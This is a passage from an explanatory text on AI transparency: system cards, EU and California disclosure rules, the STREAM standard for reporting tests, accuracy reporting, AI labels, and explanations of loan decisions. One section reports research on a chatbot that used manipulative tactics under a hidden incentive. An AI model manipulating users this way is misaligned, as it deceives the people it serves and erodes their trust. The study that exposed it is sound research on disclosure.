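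Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026 is an example of writing for particular readers. According to Allison-Hope and Wallace, Anthropic publishes these reports to help governments, security teams and other developers spot and stop similar misuse. The report therefore describes actual cases instead of listing benchmark scores, which would not help these readers recognise new cases. One case is a domestic surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali.

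### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, modelled on the specification sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet covers why someone created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. For the risk score, it might record that the training data came from five hospitals, included no children, and at one hospital gave the time staff entered a blood result instead of the time they drew the blood. A hospital with slow data entry would then know to ask how delays affect the score.

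Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in 2019. A model card identifies the model and its version, states intended and unsuitable uses, describes the training and test data, and gives results for different groups and conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes model cards as the most widely adopted format for reporting on individual models.

A system card should also cover the parts around the model, such as a chatbot's filters or the alarm threshold for a risk score. Leading AI companies now use both "model card" and "system card" for the long safety reports that accompany new models, so readers have to check whether the tests were run on the model alone or on the finished product.

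Stanford CRFM (2025), a research centre that studies large general-purpose models, collected standardised transparency reports on the flagship models of 13 companies in December 2025. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own, and the researchers prepared the other six, including those for Anthropic and DeepSeek. A common format makes companies easier to compare, but outsiders can report only the information they can find.

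### What the EU and California require

The law firm Kennedys lists three duties under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act for providers of general-purpose models. Providers must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. They must inform "downstream providers", the companies that build the model into their own systems. They must also publish a summary of the content used for training.

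A voluntary Code of Practice gives providers a way to show that they meet these duties, although Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* notes that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The code's *Model Documentation Form* puts the documentation in one place and marks who may receive each item:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
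|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Computing used in training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not included |
| Length of training | In days | A range, such as 1–3 months | Not included |
| Main training steps and choices | Included | Included | Not included |
| Types of training data source | Included | Included | Included |
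| Intended or prohibited uses | Included | Included | Included |
| Hardware and software needed | Not included | Not included | Included |

Providers should give downstream companies the information meant for them without waiting for a request. Authorities receive theirs only when the AI Office asks for it, and each request must state its legal basis and purpose. The form recommends lengths for answers, such as 20 words on the model's architecture and 400 on how the company trained it, which should discourage padding. But it has no field for test results, so a company that builds on the model also needs the provider's system card.

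None of this documentation has to be public. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, criticised the code for this and proposed public reporting. The public does receive a summary of the training data, for which the AI Office supplies a template. Its source categories include public datasets, private datasets from third parties, web crawling, users' data and synthetic data. California has a similar rule outside SB 53. According to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025), developers of generative AI already had to post documentation about their training data online.

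SB 53 requires two other kinds of document. The first is a safety framework, which a large frontier developer must publish to explain how it manages catastrophic risk across all its frontier models. It covers, among other things, the capability thresholds that would signal such a risk, the safeguards adopted in response, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from the company's own use of its models. The developer must comply with its framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A framework from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows a typical layout. It covers, in order, identifying and analysing risks, deciding which are acceptable, choosing safeguards, monitoring models after release and reporting on them.

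The second document is a transparency report on a particular model. Every frontier developer must publish one before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this information satisfies the requirement.

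These are low minimums. A frontier developer below the $500 million revenue threshold could comply without publishing any test results. A larger one has to summarise its findings on catastrophic risk but need not disclose how often the model gives wrong medical advice. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company's claims in a system card can therefore have legal consequences even if it had no duty to make them.

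### Reporting a test so that a reader can use it

STREAM, a reporting standard from August 2025, covers what these laws leave out. McCaslin and colleagues drew it up with advice from 23 experts to improve how AI companies report benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. The standard has 28 criteria, most of which apply equally well to other subjects. Together with good practice on test data, they suggest that a report should include:

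- the exact version tested, whether it is the one on release, and which safeguards were active;
- the prompts, tools, settings and number of attempts, because a low score may only mean that the testers prompted the model badly;
- the number of test items, how the testers chose them and how many times they ran the test;
- how they graded answers and, if another model did the grading, whether they checked it against human experts;
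- the uncertainty of the result and a useful comparison, such as the score of human experts;
- who wrote the test, who ran it and who paid;
- whether test items may have been in the training data;
- what score would have changed the conclusion, and whether the testers set it before they saw the results.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing with and without safeguards, because an attacker might later get around filters that worked during the test. Their sample entry gives the date and time of each version and lists a near-final version without safeguards separately from the one the company released.

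Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before STREAM. For the best-documented test in each report, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Claude report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19. No report included an example question or full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities.

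The o3 report shows how a test's format can change the conclusion drawn from it. OpenAI gave o3 and its earlier model o1 a virology troubleshooting test in which they had to pick one correct answer, and both scored 59 per cent. SecureBio, the test's designer, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but not that the easier one might fail to show an improvement.

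Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. That comparison matters much more to someone assessing danger than a modest gain over the previous Gemini. But it was imperfect, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

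The assessment's three authors had all helped to write the standard, and some judgements were subjective. To reduce bias, two analysts graded most tests independently and the companies had a chance to object. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test can satisfy every criterion as long as the report gives readers enough information to see that the test is bad.

Another difficulty is that a model may have seen the questions in training, so its score may reflect memory more than ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, advises keeping questions private to reduce that risk (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). But readers then cannot judge the test. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons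 without giving an example, so readers could not tell whether the questions required planning or only recall. Publishing one representative question, with dangerous details removed, gives readers some idea of the test at little risk to the other questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has instead begun testing models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

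Uncertainty is also easy to report badly. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common methods may rest on unstated assumptions, conflate different notions of performance or misestimate uncertainty. For example, a developer might report a model's score on 100 questions as if it were the score on all questions of that kind.

### Rewriting "95 per cent accurate"

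Suppose the information sheet for the hospital's risk score says only that it is "95 per cent accurate". The figure could come from a test of 10,000 patients with these invented results:

| | Patient declined within 24 hours | Patient did not decline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 240 | 340 | 580 |
| No alarm | 160 | 9,260 | 9,420 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

This table is a confusion matrix, which compares a system's outputs with what happened. Accuracy is the share of all patients for whom the score was right:

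accuracy = (240 + 9,260) / 10,000 = 95 per cent.

The claim is correct but almost useless. Software that never sounded an alarm would be right about all 9,600 patients who did not decline, which makes it 96 per cent accurate. What the hospital needs to know is that the score missed 160 of the 400 patients who did, or 40 per cent. The results also differ by age:

| Age | Patients | Declined | Declines missed | False alarms among patients who did not decline |
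|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 6,500 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 160 of 6,300 (2.5%) |
| 75 and over | 3,500 | 200 | 100 (50%) | 180 of 3,300 (5.5%) |

For a proportion p among n patients, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The intervals for missed declines are 24 to 36 per cent for younger patients and 43 to 57 per cent for older ones, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Although the test included 10,000 people, the precision of these figures depends on the 200 in each group who declined. A better entry would accompany the two tables and read:

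> Version 3.2, now on sale, caught 240 of 400 declines with the alarm set at 70 (60 per cent; 95 per cent confidence interval 55 to 65). "Decline" means transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death within 24 hours. Of the 580 alarms, 240 were correct (41 per cent; 37 to 45). The wards' existing warning chart, set to produce the same number of alarms, caught 208 of the declines. A university team ran the test and the provider paid for it. The team scored each adult once, on the second morning of their stay, at two hospitals between January and June 2026. Staff did not see the scores. Neither hospital had supplied training data, and the team found no test patients in the training records. The score missed half of all declines among patients aged 75 and over. Staff must not use a low score as a reason to check a patient less often. The team did not test the score on children, on pregnant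 patients or on wards that enter blood results more than two hours late, and hospitals should not use it for them.

The entry is about 180 words long, and a hospital can act on it. The hospital might set a lower threshold for older patients and accept more false alarms, or decide that the system's price is too high for catching 32 more declines than the existing chart. The right balance of errors depends on the task. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of hiring software, where one employer may care most about not missing strong candidates and another about screening out weak ones.

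Averages can hide failures in generative systems too. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations in high-stakes fields, includes a trial of software that writes statistical reports. The software averaged 0.92 out of 1, but if the trial had required at least 0.80 on each dimension, it would have failed on comparing statistical methods and on stating limitations. The researchers had not set minimum scores in advance, and they recorded that omission as a finding because a threshold chosen afterwards can be fitted to the result.

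### What a provider may withhold

A provider has good reason to withhold security details, personal data and trade secrets. Security details include unpatched weaknesses and test questions that would help someone build a weapon. Personal data includes patients' records, and sometimes a line in a table, which could identify a patient if only one 97-year-old stayed on a particular ward. Trade secrets include source code and the exact method for training a model.

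None of these is a reason to hide how often a system fails. The provider of the risk score can merge small age groups to protect patients and still publish how many declines the score missed. It can also describe how it tested the score without releasing the source code.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may redact text where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law does not require anyone outside the company to approve a redaction before publication, so readers depend on how well the developer explains it. "Removed for security reasons" explains very little. For the risk score, the provider could more usefully state that it had removed a 30-word description of a phrase that lowers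 scores, that hospitals were still installing the fix, and that it would publish the full text on a given date.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a company withholding sensitive details give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement about them. Their sample test question omits the pathogen's name and the steps for modifying it, but keeps the task's structure and its difficulty relative to the rest of the test. The statement is most useful when the outside body assesses the material rather than just confirming that the company handed it over.

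This is one form of tiered access, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. The public might get a summary of the risk score's results, while customers get the technical documents, approved researchers get the data without names, and the regulator gets everything. Access can also mean permission to test the system. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), a review of 13 risk frameworks, treats such access as separate from documentation. This matters because someone who can run a system can check claims that others have to take on trust.

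Tiered access works only if the provider publishes who can apply, who decides, how long a decision takes and whether researchers may publish what they find. Otherwise the provider could admit only friendly reviewers or block an unwelcome result. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks before their release, has published its own reports, including one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Readers therefore do not have to rely on the developer's summary of SecureBio's work.

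Developers can also report risks to governments confidentially instead of publishing them. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* offers companies a single format for such reports under three regulatory frameworks, including the EU's code. A common format should help officials compare companies, but the public will not see the comparison.

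Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. Its review of 13 organisations drew on more than 150 documents. The public now has more information about how people use AI and its possible effects on jobs, but still does not know how often harms and serious incidents occur. Keeping incident counts secret is hard to justify, because they don't show anyone how to cause an incident.

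### Why published information often fails its readers

The most common fault is publishing results without methods. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered 101,955 public results on 5,816 models and found 50,461 distinct combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Of these, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. The missing details were often as simple as the maximum answer length or the "temperature", a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary.

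The collection had results from both the developer and an outside tester for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, outside testers supplied 16.6 per cent of the basic details and developers supplied none. The true gap may be smaller, because the collection relies on leaderboards and converted data files and may miss details that developers gave in long reports.

Readers most need to know the test settings when results disagree, because otherwise they cannot tell whether one organisation made a mistake or the organisations ran different tests. For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one party had reported results. Of the 181 groups of results that several organisations had reported, 94 showed differences above the researchers' 5 per cent threshold.

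A long disclosure can be as unhelpful as none. Policymakers told Reuel and colleagues that they had little time to piece together technical details and needed clear conclusions. The researchers therefore built two views of the same record. Specialists see which settings are missing, while other readers see a plain statement that nobody documented how the testers prompted the model. A provider can do the same by opening its system card with a page on what the system is for, its worst known failures and where people should not use it, then linking each statement to the evidence.

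Late publication can make a good report useless. A hospital that signs a contract in March cannot use test results published in May to negotiate it. SB 53 requires a transparency report by the time of deployment, but a company's own use of a model does not count as deployment. A developer could therefore rely on a new frontier model internally for months before publishing anything about it.

Test results can also arrive too late for anyone to act on them. Under STREAM, companies should report how much time they allowed to interpret results before release. If a worrying result arrived the evening before a launch, readers should know that the company had one night to consider it.

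## Informing the people who use a system or are judged by it

A system card is of little use to a nurse treating a patient, or to the patient. Both need to know that AI is involved and which content it produced. If its output goes against them, they also need an explanation and a way to reach someone who can change the result.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots and other interactive systems so that people learn, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and warns that national authorities may interpret Article 50 differently.

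Because this duty depends on interaction, it doesn't cover many of the people whom AI systems judge. The patient never interacts with the hospital's risk score, and a loan applicant may only fill in an ordinary form. From December 2027, Article 26 will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them, but only for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit. That duty doesn't cover a hospital score that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device, though the hospital could still tell patients about the score on its admission form.

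Telling people that a chatbot is AI may do little to make it less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested two notices on people who discussed a policy with a persuasive chatbot. One disclosed only that the chatbot was AI, and the other added that it was trying to persuade them. The fuller notice reduced persuasion by 6.83 points compared with the AI-only notice (95 per cent confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26) and by 6.77 points compared with the control group, so the AI-only notice made almost no difference. The effect of the fuller notice was small, at a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25).

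*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested a stronger warning and found a larger effect. Its interface showed people the manipulative tactics of the chatbot they were using. Those who saw the disclosures rated the chatbot's good intentions at 3.51 on average, against 5.02 in the control group (d = 0.84), and changed their beliefs less. Their lower trust was justified because the chatbot had a hidden incentive. However, trust in AI in general fell in both groups, so a manipulative product can also reduce trust in honest ones.

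A shop could apply these findings by telling customers, "This assistant is an AI system. We have set it to recommend our own products." Article 50 requires only the first sentence, but the second gives customers a reason to compare prices elsewhere.

### Labelling AI-generated content

Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to add machine-readable marks to the output, so that other software can detect where it came from. It requires deployers to visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text published on matters of public interest.

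Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the creator economy* sets out several exceptions. Tools that only assist with editing need not mark their output, text needs no label if an editor has signed it off, and satire, fiction and art have a lighter duty. The extra time for generators already on the market ran out on 2 December, so the whole article now applies. In June, the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code that gives companies practical steps for complying.

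A label shows how a piece of content was made, which is a poor guide to whether it is true. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* summarises a 2026 meta-analysis of experiments on AI-generated misinformation, covering 60 effects from 24 publications and 33,801 participants. Labels modestly reduced the content's perceived credibility on average, but the results varied too much to justify relying on labels alone, according to the analysis. Corrections worked more consistently when people received them before the false content.

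Some labels have no measurable effect on persuasion. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy were equally persuasive whether the label named AI or a human expert as the author, even though most participants believed the label. Other labels may do harm. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* reports a study in which labels lowered trust in accurate posts about science and raised it in false ones.

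The timing of a label also matters. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that public health messages lost credibility when they disclosed AI use at the start, and that readers retained 17 per cent less of the information. People who learned of the AI use only afterwards lost trust in the organisation behind the message. Those who were told nothing did not suspect AI. A health agency might therefore be tempted to say nothing, but it would be worse off if someone found out.

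### Why disclosure can lower trust

In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona report 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, in which people who disclosed using AI at work were consistently trusted less. Trust fell by 16 per cent for grading students' work, 18 per cent for advertising and 20 per cent for graphic design, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, although people who liked technology reacted less strongly. It fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when users disclosed it themselves.

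Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* tested the effect again in 2026. The 94 participants imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 in the ChatGPT group and 2.81 in the other (d = 0.46). Because the sample was small, the approximate 95 per cent interval for d is wide, from 0.05 to 0.87. A supplementary experiment found the same pattern, but it was run by the same researchers with the same design.

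Independent studies of related questions have had mixed results. A review in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) found similar losses of trust for news, but effects in both directions for advertising. All the experiments it covered used American, British or Dutch participants. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) tested disclosures with different amounts of detail on 40 news readers. Only the detailed disclosure lowered trust, but both the short and the detailed versions led readers to check sources more often. The increase in checking is encouraging, because a disclosure ought to prompt it, but the sample was very small.

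Schilke and Reimann suggest that people who disclose using AI are penalized because observers find AI use unusual and therefore doubt the person's effort and sincerity. If so, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes normal. Their experiment supports only part of this explanation, because it randomly assigned the disclosure but only measured the doubts that followed.

These results do not show that disclosure is a mistake. In the warehouse experiment, the people who trusted the director more did not know how the letter had come about. A better test of disclosure is whether trust matches what a system or person can reliably do, which researchers call calibration. A nurse who learns that the hospital's risk score misses half of all declines among patients aged 75 and over should trust a low score less for those patients. A hospital that measured success by staff confidence would count her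 lower trust as a failure.

The penalty still matters for policy because it falls on honest people. An employee who discloses AI use loses trust immediately, while a colleague who hides it loses trust only if someone finds out. Schilke and Reimann therefore argue that compulsory disclosure needs strong enforcement.

### What the law gives people whom a system judges

People rejected by an automated system need more than a notice that AI was involved, and even an official explanation can be of little use. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in court papers, a contract costing €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

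In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company had to give the woman it had rated a concise and intelligible account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The ruling interpreted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The judges added that a national court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. The company also had to explain why its "equal weighting" account did not match the actual rating.

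An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, her value for each factor and a year of other scores, so that she could check the explanation. The EU judges did not require all of that, but they ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. They also rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases. This part of the ruling may help people like CK most, because no one outside the company can know whether the explanation is true without seeing the real calculation.

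The GDPR right covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that software makes without human involvement. A lender cannot avoid it just by buying the score from another company. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.

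Article 86 of the AI Act goes further in one respect, because it also covers decisions that people make using a high-risk system's output. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The starting date is less clear, because Article 86 sits outside the chapter with the main high-risk duties but applies only to high-risk systems on the Act's list. Usercentrics' *EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new deadline for those systems, so a rejected applicant may not be able to rely on Article 86 before then.

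American credit law takes an older and simpler approach that applies whether or not the lender used AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must generally respond within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

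| Rule | What triggers it | What the person can get | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Software alone makes a decision with serious effects | An explanation and, in most cases, human review and a chance to contest | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A deployer bases such a decision on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Doubtful before 2 December 2027 |
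| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A lender refuses credit | The principal reasons | In force |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | The refusal relies on a credit report | The name of the reporting agency, a free copy and a way to dispute errors | In force |

### One loan refusal, explained three ways

Most explanations list the factors and their weights, describe a change that would have reversed the result (a counterfactual), or give plain reasons in words. An invented loan refusal shows how each can mislead. A bank calculates

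score = 300 + 0.04 × I + 8 × A − 0.1 × D − 40 × M,

where I is monthly income in euros, A is years at the current address, D is monthly debt repayments in euros and M is the number of missed payments in the past two years. It lends to anyone who scores at least 350. The applicant earns €2,300, has lived at her address for one year, repays €340 a month and has one missed payment on record. Her score is

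300 + 92 + 8 − 34 − 40 = 326,

which leaves her 24 points short.

The bank could simply send her the formula. It is accurate, but the weights don't show which items counted against her, because that depends on the comparison. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to compare an applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with all applicants. In this example, the two methods give different answers:

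| Item | Her points | Compared with people who just passed | Compared with all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 92 | +4 | −28 |
| Years at address | 8 | −28 | −16 |
| Debt repayments | −34 | +16 | +6 |
| Missed payments | −40 | −24 | −20 |

Under the first method, her main problem is her short time at the address, and her income is slightly in her favour. Under the second, her income is the main problem. Both explanations are correct, but she would do different things depending on which one she received.

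Plain-language reasons based on either column have the same weakness and are easier to make vague. "Insufficient stability" could mean her job, her address or her payment record. "You have lived at your address for one year" is just as short, and she can check it.

A counterfactual avoids the choice of comparison group but needs a definition of "smallest". One method divides each change by the standard deviation among applicants, which measures how much they typically differ. Suppose the standard deviations are €800 for income, five years for time at an address, €300 for repayments and 0.8 for missed payments:

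| Single change | New score | Size in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Four years at the address instead of one | 350 | 0.60 |
| Income of €2,900 instead of €2,300 | 350 | 0.75 |
| Repayments of €100 instead of €340 | 350 | 0.80 |
| No missed payment | 366 | 1.25 |

The smallest change is three more years at the same address. That doesn't help someone who needs the money now, and moving to a cheaper flat would reset the count to zero. Even if she waits, the bank may have changed the formula or the pass mark by then. Combining two other changes might suit her better. Earning €250 more each month would add 10 points and repaying €140 less each month would add 14, which together would be just enough for her to qualify.

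The smallest change may also draw attention away from a mistake. Suppose the missed payment is a phone bill that she paid on time and the phone company recorded wrongly. Correcting that record would bring her score to 366 without any change in her life. A bank that sent only the smallest counterfactual would not mention the bill. For someone who wants to contest a decision, the most useful explanation covers the facts that could be wrong, even if correcting them would mean a larger change to the data.

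This formula has only four items, so the bank can calculate every figure exactly. Complex models are harder to explain. One common method fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around a single case and presents that formula's weights as the reasons. If the fit is poor, the applicant receives reasons that are easy to understand but don't accurately explain the decision.

### Whether explanations help people notice mistakes

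Seeing how a model produced a score might help bank staff notice when the score is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea in four experiments with 3,800 people, most of whom estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Within each experiment, everyone with a model saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw how the model worked.

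The simpler model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. It worked reasonably well for ordinary apartments. The crucial test was a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it at $1,516,000, which a sensible person would suspect was far too high.

Participants who could see the workings corrected that error less than those who could not. The approximate values of d below come from the published test statistics:

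| Experiment | People | What was different | How visible workings affected correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Less correction (d = 0.19) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Less correction (d = 0.34) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about the unusual layout | Less correction without the warning (d = 0.37); no significant difference with it |

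Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people failed to notice the bathrooms because the extra numbers overloaded them. The fourth experiment supports this, because a plain warning removed the disadvantage. The third is harder to interpret, since it changed the order of the tasks in more than one way.

People who saw the two-item version of the formula did predict the model's output better. The researchers could also see from the formula that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they used this to design the unusual apartment. Publishing a model's workings may therefore help a specialist find its weak points, even if showing those workings on every screen makes ordinary users worse at catching errors. The participants were members of the public doing one unfamiliar task, and loan officers or nurses might do better.

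These results suggest that a specific warning would work better than a list of weights for the hospital's risk score. A nurse who sees a message such as "blood results are three hours old" knows why this patient's score may be wrong.

### A route to challenge the result, and a person who can change it

An applicant who receives an explanation still has to recognise the error, find proof and send it to someone who can overturn the decision. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, when an automated decision is based on a contract or on consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If another law authorises the decision, that law must provide its own safeguards.

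The other rules are weaker on this point. Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation but not to a new decision. In the United States, an applicant can make a credit agency investigate an error in her file, but may then have to apply for the loan again. A bank can do better than either of these minimums. It could write to the applicant:

> We refused your loan because your score was 326 and we require 350. Software calculated the score, and no member of staff reviewed it. The items that counted most against you were your one year at your current address and a missed phone bill in March 2026. Without the missed bill, your score would have been 366. If you paid it on time, please send us proof. A lending officer who can approve your loan will look at your case and reply within 14 days. You can also ask for a copy of the data we used, or complain to the data protection authority.

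The letter uses plain reasons and a counterfactual, but the bank chose the counterfactual because the applicant can check the fact behind it.

The officer's review adds little if it only repeats the calculation. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the model's prediction for the three-bathroom apartment gave higher estimates on average than people who had no model. A loan officer who first sees a score of 326 could be drawn towards refusal in the same way. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people to record their own judgement before they see the model's prediction, but say this needs testing.

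A bank could run that test itself by giving officers 40 old applications with known errors inserted, showing the score first for half and last for the rest. If officers corrected 17 of 20 errors when the score came last but only 9 of 20 when it came first, the bank would have good reason to hide the score until they had reached a view. If they corrected hardly any in either order, the bank would need to give them more time, better evidence or more authority before offering applicants a human review.

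## Keeping published information accurate when the system changes

A system card describes the system that its provider tested before release. The provider usually keeps adjusting the product after release, often without retraining the model. The card can therefore become inaccurate within a month, even though the product name and the published figures stay the same.

### How a system changes while its model stays the same

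A provider can change a chatbot's behaviour through any of the parts around the model, or by running the same model with less exact arithmetic:

| Part | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Instructions | A new limit on the length of answers |
| Filters | A stricter filter stops questions about drug doses |
| Retrieval (looking up documents to add to a request) | A new treatment guideline replaces an old one |
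| Routing | Short questions go to a cheaper model |
| Numerical precision (how exactly the computer stores and calculates numbers) | Rounding the weights cuts costs but alters some answers |

In March and April 2026, three changes of this kind made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, worse for some users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the history:

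- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long delays had made the program appear frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April after complaints.
- On 26 March it tried to save computing by clearing old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so the assistant became forgetful and repetitive until 10 April.
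- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It removed the instruction four days later, after one test showed a 3 per cent drop in performance.

Anthropic had tried the word limit internally for several weeks without seeing any loss of quality. Engineers found the drop only when they removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests.

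Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs from the previous summer. One sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first, but a routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers raised this to 16 per cent in the worst hour. Another bug surfaced when engineers tried to fix a mismatch in numerical precision, and it sometimes made the software discard the most likely next word.

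*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent change as one that materially affects what users experience and that the provider does not publicly disclose. The lower reasoning setting was not silent, because Anthropic explained it in a message inside the product. The memory bug was silent, but the company did not yet know there was anything to disclose. In both years, its own tests missed the faults at first, and engineers found them through users' complaints.

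The same kinds of change can make a safety report obsolete. Suppose a system card states that a chatbot refused 98 per cent of dangerous chemistry requests. A month later, the provider loosens a filter that had been blocking students' homework, and the rate falls to 91 per cent. The model is the same and the card is still online, but the 98 per cent figure describes a version of the system that is no longer available. Safety testing generally assumes that a provider trains a model, freezes it, tests it and then deploys it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). However, a provider can still change the filter after freezing the model's weights.

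### Whether a safety report matches the system in service

Abraham and Bucknall examined whether outsiders can connect published safety results to the systems they use. They scored nine providers on 29 questions, using public documents and ordinary access to each provider's application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model. They also assessed seven companies that host other firms' models for customers.

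The providers averaged 44.4 per cent of the maximum score. OpenAI earned the most points, 23 out of 37, and Meta the fewest, with 8. The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals:

| What the provider offers | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers that include a version or date | 9 |
| A public change log or release notes | 8 |
| Safety results with figures | 7 |
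| A documented way to keep using one exact snapshot | 5 |
| A list of which snapshot each general model name currently means | 2 |
| Release notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
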